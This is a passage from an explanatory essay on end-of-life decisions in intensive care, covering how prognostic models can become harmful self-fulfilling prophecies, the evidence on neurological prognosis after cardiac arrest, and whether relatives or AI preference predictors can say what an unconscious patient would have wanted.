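The threshold also depends on what "recovery" means. For Mr A, it would mean living in a nursing home at best. If he would value that life only a little, B is small and the threshold is high. If he would consider it worse than death, B is negative and no chance of survival is high enough to justify treatment, so even a perfect survival model would be of almost no use to him.

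The formula allows for only two outcomes, but patients may survive with anything from a weak hand to permanent unconsciousness, and each possibility would need its own probability and value. It counts the burden of treatment only for those who die. Survivors bear it too, so B has to be the value of recovery minus that burden. The formula gives stopping a value of zero, though a patient may place great value on dying peacefully with his family around him. It omits the interests of relatives and of another patient who needs the bed. It also concerns only what would be good for the patient. If Mr A could speak for himself and refused the ventilator, his doctors would have to stop, whatever the result of the calculation.

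The formula also treats the decision as final, when doctors can continue for a week and then look again. In an invented example, 100 patients like Mr A each have a 10% chance of recovery and a B of four times H, so the formula recommends stopping. After one week, 20 of them show the agreed signs of improvement, including nine of the ten who would recover. Doctors continue treating those 20 and stop treating the other 80. The nine recoveries are worth 36H. The 11 patients who improve but later die bear a burden of 11H, and the 80 whose treatment stops after a week bear a fifth of H each, or 16H in total. The balance is 9H in favour of the one-week trial, compared with zero for stopping at once and a loss of 50H for treating everyone to the end. However, one of the 80 would have recovered if treatment had continued, which is not apparent from the total.

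## Can a prediction help to cause the death it predicts?

Suppose Mr A's doctors stop his ventilator because the model gave him a 10% chance of leaving hospital alive, and he dies that evening. Anyone who later checks the model against the hospital's records will count his death as a correct prediction, even if he was the one patient in ten who would have lived. A prediction that helps to cause the outcome it predicts, here by prompting doctors to withdraw treatment, is a self-fulfilling prophecy.

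A prediction that helps to cause a death is the central problem for non-maleficence because the harm is so hard to see. A doctor who is too hopeful discovers the mistake when the patient dies despite continued treatment, but if a doctor is too pessimistic and treatment is withdrawn, the patient dies as expected and the mistake stays hidden. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, argue that doctors develop their judgment through this kind of feedback, so deaths after withdrawal can reinforce mistaken pessimism.

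A death that a prediction helps to cause harms the patient only if they would have recovered and would have wanted that chance. It can also harm later patients, whose families may hear an estimated chance of recovery that earlier withdrawals have lowered.

### How a harmful model can look more accurate

A hypothetical hospital treats all its ventilated patients until they recover or die. In group A, 20 of 100 patients survive, and in group B, 60 of 100 do. Researchers use these records to build a perfectly calibrated model, which gives each patient in group A a 20% chance of survival and each patient in group B a 60% chance.

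The hospital then decides to withdraw treatment from anyone with a chance of survival below 30%. Another 200 patients arrive, with the same illnesses in the same proportions. Doctors withdraw treatment from everyone in group A, and one patient survives. Group B gets the same treatment as before, and 60 survive.

| | Before doctors used the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in group A | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
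| Survivors in group B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Deaths in both groups | 120 | 139 |
| Share of group A who died, as predicted | 80% | 99% |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.85 |

Nineteen more patients have died, and the model's AUC has gone up. Before the change, there were 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs of a survivor and a patient who died. In 4,800 of them, the survivor came from group B and the other patient from group A, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 4,000, both came from the same group, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUC was therefore (4,800 + 2,000) ÷ 9,600, or 0.71. After the change, there are 61 × 139 = 8,479 pairs, of which 5,940 are correct and 2,499 are ties, so the AUC is 0.85.

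Almost all the false positives are missing from the records too. As before, Group A included 20 people who would recover with treatment, but 19 of them died, so an auditor would find only one false positive.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved that this does not depend on particular numbers. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors act on it, and harmful if a group of patients then does worse than before. Their proof assumes that a single yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups, and that doctors used to treat everybody, or nobody, and now treat only one of the groups. It also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that neither death nor survival is certain in either group.

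Under these assumptions, the AUC cannot fall if treatment never lowers anyone's chance of survival and doctors give it only to patients with a good prediction. In the invented hospital, group B's treatment has not changed, so neither has its survival. Withdrawal lowers survival in group A, which widens the survival gap between the groups and makes patients easier to rank. This holds whether the model's original AUC was high or low, so good results in earlier tests, even at other hospitals, do not protect patients.

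Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give dying cancer patients less radiotherapy because of its side effects. It decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival, which a model estimates from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond better to it. The hospital therefore treats the patients who benefit least, and the model's AUC improves.

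A model's AUC can fall because doctors are using its predictions to save patients. If the doctors in the invented hospital had responded to a low prediction by giving group A an effective extra treatment, and 40 had survived instead of 20, the AUC would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would then have abandoned a tool that was saving 20 lives in every 200 patients.

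The proof does not directly cover ordinary intensive care, because doctors there already withdraw treatment from some patients and not others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to later work. But in their simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

### Does checking calibration solve the problem?

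A calibration check would have caught the harm in the invented hospital, since the model gave group A a 20% chance of survival and only 1% survived. But Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a model that passes the check both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to survival.

If the model was calibrated both before and after the policy changed, 20% of group A survived under the old policy and 20% survive under the new one. So either doctors kept treating group A as before, or the treatment they stopped had no effect on survival. The same reasoning applies to group B. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model like this is useless for treatment decisions.

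That conclusion goes too far for decisions to withdraw treatment. Suppose that nobody in group A could survive, with or without a ventilator. A model that gave them a 0% chance of survival would stay calibrated whether doctors acted on it or ignored it. But if doctors acted on it, 100 people would avoid days of tubes and sedation, which would make their last days better. A calibration check would not detect that benefit.

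When a model fails the check, the usual advice is to update it with recent data, which can be dangerous. In the invented hospital, the updated model would give group A a 1% chance. It would have an AUC of 0.85 and be well calibrated for as long as doctors kept withdrawing treatment. A patient who would accept the burdens of treatment for a 20% chance, but not for a 1% chance, would now agree to stop. The updated model would pass the check before and after its introduction because introducing it would change nothing, and the 19 avoidable deaths would continue.

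According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, American and European drug regulators plan for medical AI to be monitored after its release, but mostly for how well it predicts. In this hospital, the updated model would pass that kind of monitoring.

### Did patients die who might have recovered?

Researchers have studied self-fulfilling prophecies most closely in patients who remain in a coma after their heart has stopped and restarted. Lack of oxygen may have injured the brain, and doctors use several tests to judge how badly. Nolan, Sandroni and colleagues (2025) report in *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine Guidelines 2025* that most of the patients who later die do so after doctors have made this judgment and withdrawn treatment.

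*Serum neuron-specific enolase as predictor of outcome in comatose cardiac-arrest survivors*, an older study, describes 97 patients, and 93% of the deaths were associated with a decision to withdraw treatment. One test in the study checked whether stimulating a nerve in the arm produced a signal in the brain. Among patients whose doctors had decided to withdraw treatment, median survival was 4 days if the signal was absent and 13 days if it was present. The test result may well have influenced how soon doctors stopped treatment, and the deaths then counted as evidence that the tests predict poor outcomes.

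Elmer and colleagues tried to estimate how many such patients could have recovered. They used the records of 2,391 adults who were comatose after a cardiac arrest and were treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 either left without regaining consciousness or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 died with their potential for recovery uncertain.

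The researchers recruited 38 international experts and presented each case by video to three or four of them, along with the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity. Each expert estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The reviews took more than a thousand hours of the experts' time.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | All the experts did |
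|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

A patient counted towards the 63.8% if even one of three or four experts estimated at least a 1% chance of recovery, so the figure does not mean that nearly two-thirds of these patients would have lived. The typical estimate was below 1%, and the experts all agreed on a chance as high as Mr A's 10% for only 18 patients. "Recovery" also included patients who were conscious but depended on others.

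Of the 1,431 patients who died, 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest, typically within a day. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis, but a poor neurological prognosis may have played no part in these deaths.

Other features of the study could have made the estimates too low. The experts knew that the patients had died, and knowing the outcome can make it seem inevitable. They had also gained their experience in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken predictions, because the patient dies. As a test, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered and concealed the outcome, and no expert put the chance of recovery at 25% or less. But the experts saw information recorded up to hospital discharge, by which time a recovering patient is probably easy to recognise, so the test is weak evidence of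 how well they judged the difficult cases.

The disagreement among the experts is more troubling than any single percentage. In 18.9% of cases, their estimates differed by at least three steps on a seven-step scale. Three steps separate a chance of at most 1% from a chance of 10% to 25%, and a family could hear either figure depending on which expert was on duty.

Some patients may also have died before they had time to show that they could recover. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological prognosis happened within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. A quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

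Elmer and colleagues do not claim that any particular withdrawal was wrong, since a surrogate can reasonably choose to stop treatment when recovery is still possible. Their data cannot show how many patients would have lived. The share with a good outcome would be 26% if none of the 1,431 could have recovered and 86% if all of them could have.

### What happened when treatment continued?

The most direct way to find out whether a bad sign is misleading is to keep treating patients who have it. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest. They excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment within four weeks and lost track of nine more. A year later, 33 of the remaining 101 patients had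 a good outcome, meaning no worse than moderate disability, and eight of those 33 had no symptoms.

The researchers looked at four signs of severe brain injury:

- The pupils do not react to light and the eyes do not blink when touched.
- An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, shows a "highly malignant" pattern, such as almost no background activity.
- Stimulating a nerve in the arm produces no signal on either side of the brain.
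- The blood contains a high level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release.

In the first week, absent reflexes alone wrongly suggested a poor outcome in 5 of 29 patients who later recovered well, and the EEG alone did so in 2 of 19. By the end of the second week, using each patient's latest result, these errors fell to 1 of 33 for reflexes and none of 20 for the EEG.

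Combining signs improved prediction. Of the fifteen patients with two or more signs in the first week, one recovered well. That patient had absent reflexes and a malignant EEG, but neither sign remained by the second week. Sixteen patients had two or more signs within 14 days, and none recovered well.

A small study may find no errors even if the rule it tests is sometimes wrong. If a rule is wrong about a share r of the patients who will recover, the chance that it is wrong about none of n such patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. If a rule requiring two or more signs were wrong about 9% of these patients, a study with 33 of them would still find no errors just under 5% of the time. The upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 9% at best, because the rule could have been tested on at most 33 patients with good outcomes. For the EEG alone, with 20 good outcomes, the limit is about 14%.

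A family instead wants to know how many patients with the same two signs as their relative recover. In this study none of the 16 such patients did, but the true recovery rate could be as high as 17%.

If just one of the 39 excluded patients had two signs and would have recovered, the rule would have been wrong for 1 of 34 patients. Goetze and colleagues found that the excluded patients' signs were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment, which makes it less likely that many could have recovered. But they also built a statistical model from the patients whose treatment had continued and applied it to 30 of the excluded patients, and it gave a 36-year-old only a 20% chance of a poor outcome. They think doctors withdrew treatment in such cases because of disease in other organs. This is plausible, but nobody can check what would have happened if treatment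 had continued.

The study was not free of self-fulfilling prophecies either. Doctors and families knew the test results, and 43 of the 101 patients died within the year. The researchers did not systematically record why they died, or whether anybody limited treatment after the first four weeks.

Data on more patients come from places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares 497 patients from two international trials, whose doctors had withdrawn treatment more than 72 hours after cardiac arrest, with 1,220 patients from South Korea and Italy whose treatment had continued. The researchers applied the 2021 European guidelines, which also look for two or more bad signs. Of the patients whose treatment continued, 326 in Korea and 87 in Italy met this standard, and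 none recovered well. For the Korean group alone, the upper limit on the true share who recover well is about 0.9%. This is much stronger evidence for the rule than the German study provides.

This evidence still does not prove that the rule never fails. Elmer and colleagues point out that doctors who expect a poor outcome may treat less intensively even where they cannot withdraw treatment, so a milder form of the self-fulfilling prophecy could be affecting outcomes in Korea and Italy.

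The results were very different when Lagebrant and colleagues included patients with fewer than two signs. They matched each patient whose treatment had stopped with a similar patient whose treatment had continued. One of 298 patients recovered well after withdrawal, compared with 55 of their 298 Korean matches. In the Italian comparison, none of 166 patients recovered well after withdrawal, compared with 43 of their 166 matches. After adjusting for differences in risk, they estimated that 17% to 18% of all the patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have recovered well if it had continued.

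That average combines patients whose chances differed greatly depending on their signs. About 300 of the 497 had two or more signs, and probably none of them would have recovered well. If so, all 88 recoveries in the Korean estimate would have to come from the other 193 patients, or 46% of them. The true share may be lower. Doctors may have withdrawn treatment for good reasons missing from the records, such as other serious illness, and the matched patients came from different countries and different kinds of study. Even if the true share were half as high, withdrawal would have ended the lives of many people who could have lived independently.

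Continuing treatment can also harm patients. Among matched patients with two or more signs whose treatment continued, 15% in Korea and 25% in Italy survived, all with severe disability. No such patient survived after withdrawal. Many people would regard that survival as worse than death, so non-maleficence gives doctors a reason to avoid overtreatment as well as premature withdrawal.

### Waiting and combining signs

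In the 2025 European guidelines, Nolan and colleagues use both remedies. They advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours before reaching a conclusion and to rule out other explanations, such as lingering sedatives. A poor outcome is then likely if an unconscious patient has at least two of six signs. Four are those in the German study, though with a lower cut-off for the blood protein (60 micrograms per litre instead of 90). The other two are prolonged, generalised muscle jerks within the first 72 hours and widespread brain injury on a scan. Resuscitation Council UK gives the same advice.

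Nolan and colleagues recommend against using neurofilament light, the blood protein that had 100% specificity in the study of 22 patients, because researchers have not found consistent cut-offs and most of the evidence comes from tests meant only for research.

Waiting gives slow recoveries time to appear. In the German study, patients' best score over two weeks on a bedside scale of responsiveness helped to distinguish those who would recover, while their best score in the first week did not. Waiting also means more days of intensive care for patients who will not recover. Some patients will begin to breathe on their own while doctors wait, so there will be no ventilator to withdraw if their outlook turns out to be terrible.

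Waiting can also make some tests less informative. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* reports that at 12 hours, highly malignant EEG patterns identify about half of the patients who will do badly, but after a week they identify only about 10%. Goetze and colleagues still found such patterns in 44% of these patients in the second week, so the decline may vary between groups of patients.

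Delay alone does not make withdrawal safe. Lagebrant and colleagues compared withdrawals before and after the median time of 143 hours. In the later group, 54% of patients had two or more signs, compared with 71% in the earlier group, and 23% to 30% of the patients matched to them recovered well, compared with 10% to 15%. Doctors had apparently stopped treatment early in the clearest cases and later in the doubtful ones. The outcome of a patient who is still unconscious after a week may be hard to predict, and doctors may lose patience and withdraw treatment while it is still uncertain.

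Combining signs works best when their errors have different causes. If one sign misleads in 17% of recovering patients and another in 10%, and the errors are independent, both mislead in fewer than 2%. If sedation causes both errors, the figure could be as high as 10%. In the German study, absent reflexes and a malignant EEG misled together in 1 of 18 recovering patients in the first week. One patient is too few to show that the errors were linked, but sedatives can affect both tests, so doctors have to exclude their effects first. Errors could also be linked if a hospital counted an AI model's reading of an EEG and a doctor's reading of the same EEG as two signs.

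A strict rule leaves many patients without a clear prognosis. Two or more signs identified fewer than a quarter of the German patients who did badly. *The neurological phoenix*, a review of the 2025 guidelines, says that they formally recognise an indeterminate outcome and advise prolonged observation in such cases. Given what happened to the Korean and Italian patients with fewer than two signs, doctors should not take "indeterminate" to mean "hopeless".

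The guidelines also recommend discussing prognosis separately from withdrawal. The trial protocol in *Fever management with or without a temperature control device* goes further and assigns the prognosis to an outside doctor, who makes no recommendation about withdrawal. This prevents one pessimistic person from deciding both the prognosis and whether to withdraw treatment. The prognosis can still be self-fulfilling, because whoever decides about withdrawal may act on it.

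### Correcting the records that models learn from

None of the six signs in the European guidelines is an AI model's overall prediction, but AI could help to measure some of them. *Outcome prediction of cardiac arrest with automatically computed gray-white matter ratio* describes software that measures the contrast between grey and white matter on a brain scan. This contrast falls when the injured brain swells. Doctors took the scans a median of 88 minutes after resuscitation. The software may measure the contrast more consistently than doctors do, but the researchers judged its predictions against survival and recovery at hospital discharge. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients whose scans look bad, the software will seem to have predicted their deaths.

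The model by Goetze and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because no patient in its data had treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. Its AUC was 0.925 when it included the patients' best responsiveness scores. However, the researchers built it with data from only 74 patients and have not tested it at other hospitals.

Most developers have records from ordinary hospitals, where doctors withdrew treatment from some patients but not others. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Krijthe, Peek and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model meant to guide a treatment decision must estimate the patient's risk under each option. Mr A's daughter needs to know his chance of survival if treatment continues. If a model ignores past withdrawals, it estimates instead the chance of survival for patients like him given how often doctors used to stop treatment.

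An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Of 100 past patients, 40 were moderately ill and 60 were severely ill.

| | Treatment continued | Survived | Treatment withdrawn (all died) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Severely ill | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| All | 50 | 17 | 50 |

A model that counts every death would put the average chance of survival at 17%. Leaving out the patients whose treatment was withdrawn would raise it to 17 of 50, or 34%, which is too high because doctors mostly continued treating the healthier patients. Reweighting the records corrects for this by having each patient whose treatment continued also represent similar patients whose treatment stopped. With continued treatment, half of the moderately ill patients survived, as did a tenth of the severely ill. Applying those rates to all 40 moderately ill and 60 severely ill patients gives an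 estimated 20 and 6 survivors, or 26% overall.

This works only if the records contain the doctors' reasons for stopping treatment. If the 40 severely ill patients whose treatment was withdrawn also had failing livers that nobody recorded, 26% is too optimistic. And if doctors had withdrawn treatment from all 60 severely ill patients, there would be no similar patients who stayed on treatment to represent them, and no statistical method could recover the missing information. In the invented hospital with groups A and B, this happened to group A.

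Elmer and colleagues suggest filling such gaps with experts' estimates of what would have happened. That may be better than assuming everyone who died was bound to die, but a model trained on those estimates would inherit the experts' disagreements and any pessimism they share.

Mr A's doctors could therefore ask the model's developers how they handled patients whose treatment was withdrawn. If the developers counted these patients as deaths, his 10% estimate may be too low, and nobody can say by how much without looking at the records. The rule about two signs is for coma after cardiac arrest, so it doesn't apply to Mr A, whose lungs are failing.

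### Testing what a model does to patients

Better data can make a prediction more accurate, but only comparing patients whose doctors see the prediction with patients whose doctors don't can show whether using it does harm. Running the model without showing doctors the results prevents it from prompting withdrawals. However, doctors will still withdraw treatment on their own judgment, and the records can't show which of those patients would have survived if treatment had continued.

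Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or units get access to the model and compare outcomes for all patients in both groups. In the invented hospital, 80 of 200 patients would survive in the units without the model and 61 of 200 in the units with it. The trial would show the 19 additional deaths, even though nobody could tell which patients had died because of the prediction. Such a trial is also easier to justify than one that randomly assigns patients to have treatment withdrawn, since doctors and families still make every decision.

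Trials can easily miss a small harm unless they are very large. If a model lowered survival from 40% to 38%, there would be 20 more deaths for every 1,000 patients. A trial would need more than 9,000 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and still more because patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes. *EEG-guided early cessation of sedation and TTM in patients after cardiac arrest* (2026) reports a test of EEG-guided care in which doctors stopped sedation and temperature control early, but the study was too small to detect differences in long-term neurological recovery.

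A trial would need to record deaths, how survivors are living six months or a year later, and whether each patient would have made the same decision to continue or stop treatment.

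## Can an algorithm say what an unconscious patient would have wanted?

Even with a perfect estimate of Mr A's chances, his daughter would still have to work out whether he would have wanted treatment at those odds. One reason for asking her is that relatives are supposed to know the patient best. Researchers test this by asking patients what treatment they would want in an imagined situation, then separately asking their relatives to predict the answer.

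### How well do relatives know the patient's wishes?

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, combines 16 of these studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke and will probably never wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to restart the heart if it stops. Across all the scenarios, surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

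Surrogates' 68% accuracy is better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, though some writers say surrogates do no better than chance. But 68% is less impressive than it sounds. In an American survey of 1,311 adults, 75% said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A stranger who answered "no" for all of them would be right 75% of the time.

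Some results are much closer to chance. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a study in which older people said which states of health they would find acceptable if they became seriously ill. For each state, only 54% to 59% of surrogates knew the patient's view. The three-quarters of surrogates who were "extremely confident" that they knew were right no more often than the others. A doctor therefore can't judge how reliable Mr A's daughter is from how sure she sounds.

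Discussing a patient's values and preferences may improve surrogates' accuracy more than the 2006 review found. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median accuracy of 71%. It includes a study of 60 patient-surrogate pairs in which surrogates were more accurate after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. In another study, of 50 pairs, surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. Both studies are small and date from the 1990s.

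Doctors would probably guess less accurately than surrogates. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, cite several studies in which physicians predicted patients' wishes less accurately than surrogates did. They also suspect that surrogates predict less accurately at a real bedside than in these tests, because they are frightened, grieving and trying to follow complicated medical facts.

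Surrogates may misjudge a patient's wishes partly because they choose what they would want for themselves. *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (Psychiatric News, 2026) summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 people, published by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues in October 2026. Respondents read about an unconscious 85-year-old with a sudden, severe illness. When the patient had normal cognition, 39.8% endorsed life-sustaining treatment, compared with 21.5% when the patient had dementia. Respondents who would want such treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it.

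Vasquez, in *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients*, gives figures from an earlier survey that show how large this effect can be.

| Respondent's preference for themselves | Recommended life-extending care for a patient with dementia | For a patient without dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort care | 11% | 49% |
| Life extension despite disability | 51% | 92% |

The respondent's own preference made a difference of about 40 percentage points, roughly as much as the patient's dementia did.

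These respondents were judging strangers, and someone who knows little about a patient may reasonably start from their own preferences. Mr A's daughter knows much more about her father. In the 2026 survey, respondents were 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend life-sustaining treatment if the patient had dementia, even when the patient had requested it in an advance directive. That is harder to excuse. Perhaps some of them assumed that the patient had written the directive before the dementia began.

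### Do patients' preferences stay the same?

A patient's own answer may depend on what they know. In *Overestimation of survival rates of cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a national survey of older adults in Switzerland, 65.2% wanted doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped. Only 9.3% knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after resuscitation outside a hospital. Those who knew were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation. They may also have differed from the rest in other ways, so teaching everyone the facts might change fewer minds than this suggests.

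Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would choose if they understood their situation. A predictor trained on the stated preferences of misinformed people could predict those preferences perfectly and still give the wrong guidance.

Details of the situation matter too. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people used five scenarios to teach a prototype AI agent to make medical decisions for them. Nine changed at least one stated preference during the process. One participant came to see resuscitation as a burden and sharply lowered the settings for how much pain and cost to accept. But some participants changed their settings to steer the agent, not because their views had shifted, so the study is weak evidence that preferences are unstable.

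### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz and colleagues wondered whether a computer could predict a patient's wishes as accurately as the family. They wrote a simple rule based on American opinion polls. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of surviving with the ability to reason, remember and communicate. Otherwise, it predicts refusal.

The researchers tried the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies. It matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for surrogates. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The researchers had left out states of health that the polls did not cover, and where a scenario gave no percentages, they decided whether its wording was hopeful. The test was therefore fairly favorable to the rule. Still, the rule was about as accurate as people who had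 known the patients for years, even though it used no information about the individual patients.

The rule would predict that Mr A wants treatment, provided he could still think and talk if he survived, because his 10% chance of survival is above the 1% cut-off. Under the earlier threshold formula, a 1% cut-off implies that he gives recovery 99 times as much weight as the burden of treatment. The rule does not take into account what he said about nursing homes.

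In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed version, the patient preference predictor. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, explain how it would work. Researchers would ask many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and about what treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would estimate how strongly each characteristic correlates with each choice. When a patient lost capacity, a clinician would enter the patient's characteristics and condition, and the model would return the probability that the patient would want a given treatment.

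Suppose 1,000 men of Mr A's age, with similar illnesses and backgrounds, had considered a tracheostomy that offered a one-in-ten chance of surviving to live in a nursing home, and 700 had refused it. The predictor would estimate about a 70% chance that Mr A would refuse, but this would not show whether he was like the 700 who refused or the 300 who did not.

Rid and Wendler described three possible uses for the result. It could inform the discussion, serve as a default unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a stronger default that holds unless there is compelling evidence that it conflicts with the patient's values.

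### Predicting from the patient's own words

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal object that Mr A's age and education are not his reasons for wanting or refusing anything. In response, the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after a cardiac arrest. She depends on artificial nutrition and hydration and has no advance directive. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

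A P4 would start from a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word. They would then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on a smaller collection of texts. For S, these might include her emails, social media posts and medical records, along with any answers she had given to questions about her values. Fine-tuning would make the model more likely to produce what S would have written. Developers could give the most important texts more influence by repeating them during training.

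Someone would then describe S's condition and ask whether she would want treatment to continue. The model could also produce reasons for its answer.

Personalised patient preference prediction is still a proposal. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) write that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, though some of them are working on one.

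### How accurate are the predictions?

The most direct test so far is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and others. It used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a study of ageing, rather than a language model. The researchers built three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, another used information that a hospital would probably have on record, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. They trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had used every fifth for testing.

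All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was right 70.6% of the time. But if 65.2% of these participants wanted resuscitation, as in the other Swiss study, always answering "yes" would have been only about five percentage points less accurate than the best model.

Accuracy also gives equal weight to two very different mistakes. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse treatment, the patient may die when he wanted to live. If it wrongly predicts that he would accept, he may spend weeks on a ventilator against his wishes. Always answering "yes" to treatment avoids the first mistake but makes the second for every patient who would refuse.

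The evidence on language models is less direct. Earp and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues in which models given interviews with people predicted the interviewees' attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. That figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so the models got a smaller share of the answers right. The researchers also did not ask participants whether they would want to come off a ventilator.

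*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* comes closer to medical decisions. Its researchers used the answers of people with a history of cancer to create 50 synthetic patients, then asked GPT-4 to predict which of two treatments each would choose. The treatments differed in ways such as expected survival, health limitations and cost. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues put the accuracy of such models at about 70% for average choices among people with similar preferences. They say it is unclear whether the models can predict individual choices when people's preferences differ, which a P4 would have to do.

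Some evidence suggests that language models can't easily predict a particular person's choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested predictions of how individuals would allocate kidneys. Showing language models 20 of a person's choices brought little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted that person's other choices correctly about 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. Choosing who gets a kidney differs from choosing one's own treatment, and the language models were given the examples in the prompt, not fine-tuned on them. Still, the result suggests that Mr A's answers to 20 direct questions, asked before he fell ill, might have been more useful for predicting his wishes than years of his emails.

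A predictor about as accurate as a relative could reassure a family that already agreed with it, but it would do little to settle a dispute. Suppose that relatives are right about 68% of patients, a predictor is right about 70.6%, and their mistakes are independent. Of 100 patients:

| | Relative right | Relative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor right | 48 | 23 |
| Predictor wrong | 20 | 9 |

The surrogate and the predictor agree about 57 patients and are right about 48 of them, or 84%. They disagree about the other 43, and the predictor is right about 23 of those, or 53%, barely better than a coin toss. If both tend to miss unusual wishes, their mistakes are not independent, and they will be right in less than 84% of the cases where they agree. A predictor that was right about 90% of all patients would be right in about 81% of the disagreements. This supports an argument by Nikola Biller-Andorno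 and colleagues, quoted by Earp and colleagues, that a P4 used to challenge surrogates or settle their disputes should clearly outperform them.

No test can fully establish how accurate a predictor is for patients who have already lost capacity. Many of them die, and those who recover may have changed their minds because of what they went through. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing capacity. This is reasonable, and researchers test surrogates the same way, but it measures what people say about an imagined illness.

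### Does a correct prediction respect autonomy?

*Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* (Starke and Jox, 2024) argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the reasoning behind the patient's preferences, which comes from knowing the person and their story. A language model may predict those preferences correctly without this understanding, and so without respecting the patient's autonomy. Starke and Jox published their own survey-based predictor a year later.

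Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment in a coma, even if nobody knows why. They add that if surrogates often understood patients' reasons, they would probably predict patients' choices more accurately than they do.

That reply works if Grandpa's situation is the one he had in mind. Suppose Mr A dreaded nursing homes because he thought he would never see his daughter there, but she now plans to move back from overseas and live nearby. Someone who knows only that he said "no nursing homes" would get his wishes wrong, because his reason no longer applies. Knowing a patient's reasons helps us work out what a preference implies in circumstances the patient did not foresee.

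Earp and colleagues say that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions. In their example, it cites a man's email saying that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as his friend's father was after a stroke. A relative could look for the email and decide how much it counts, but she could not tell whether it affected the prediction, because a language model can produce a plausible justification for an answer it reached in some other way.

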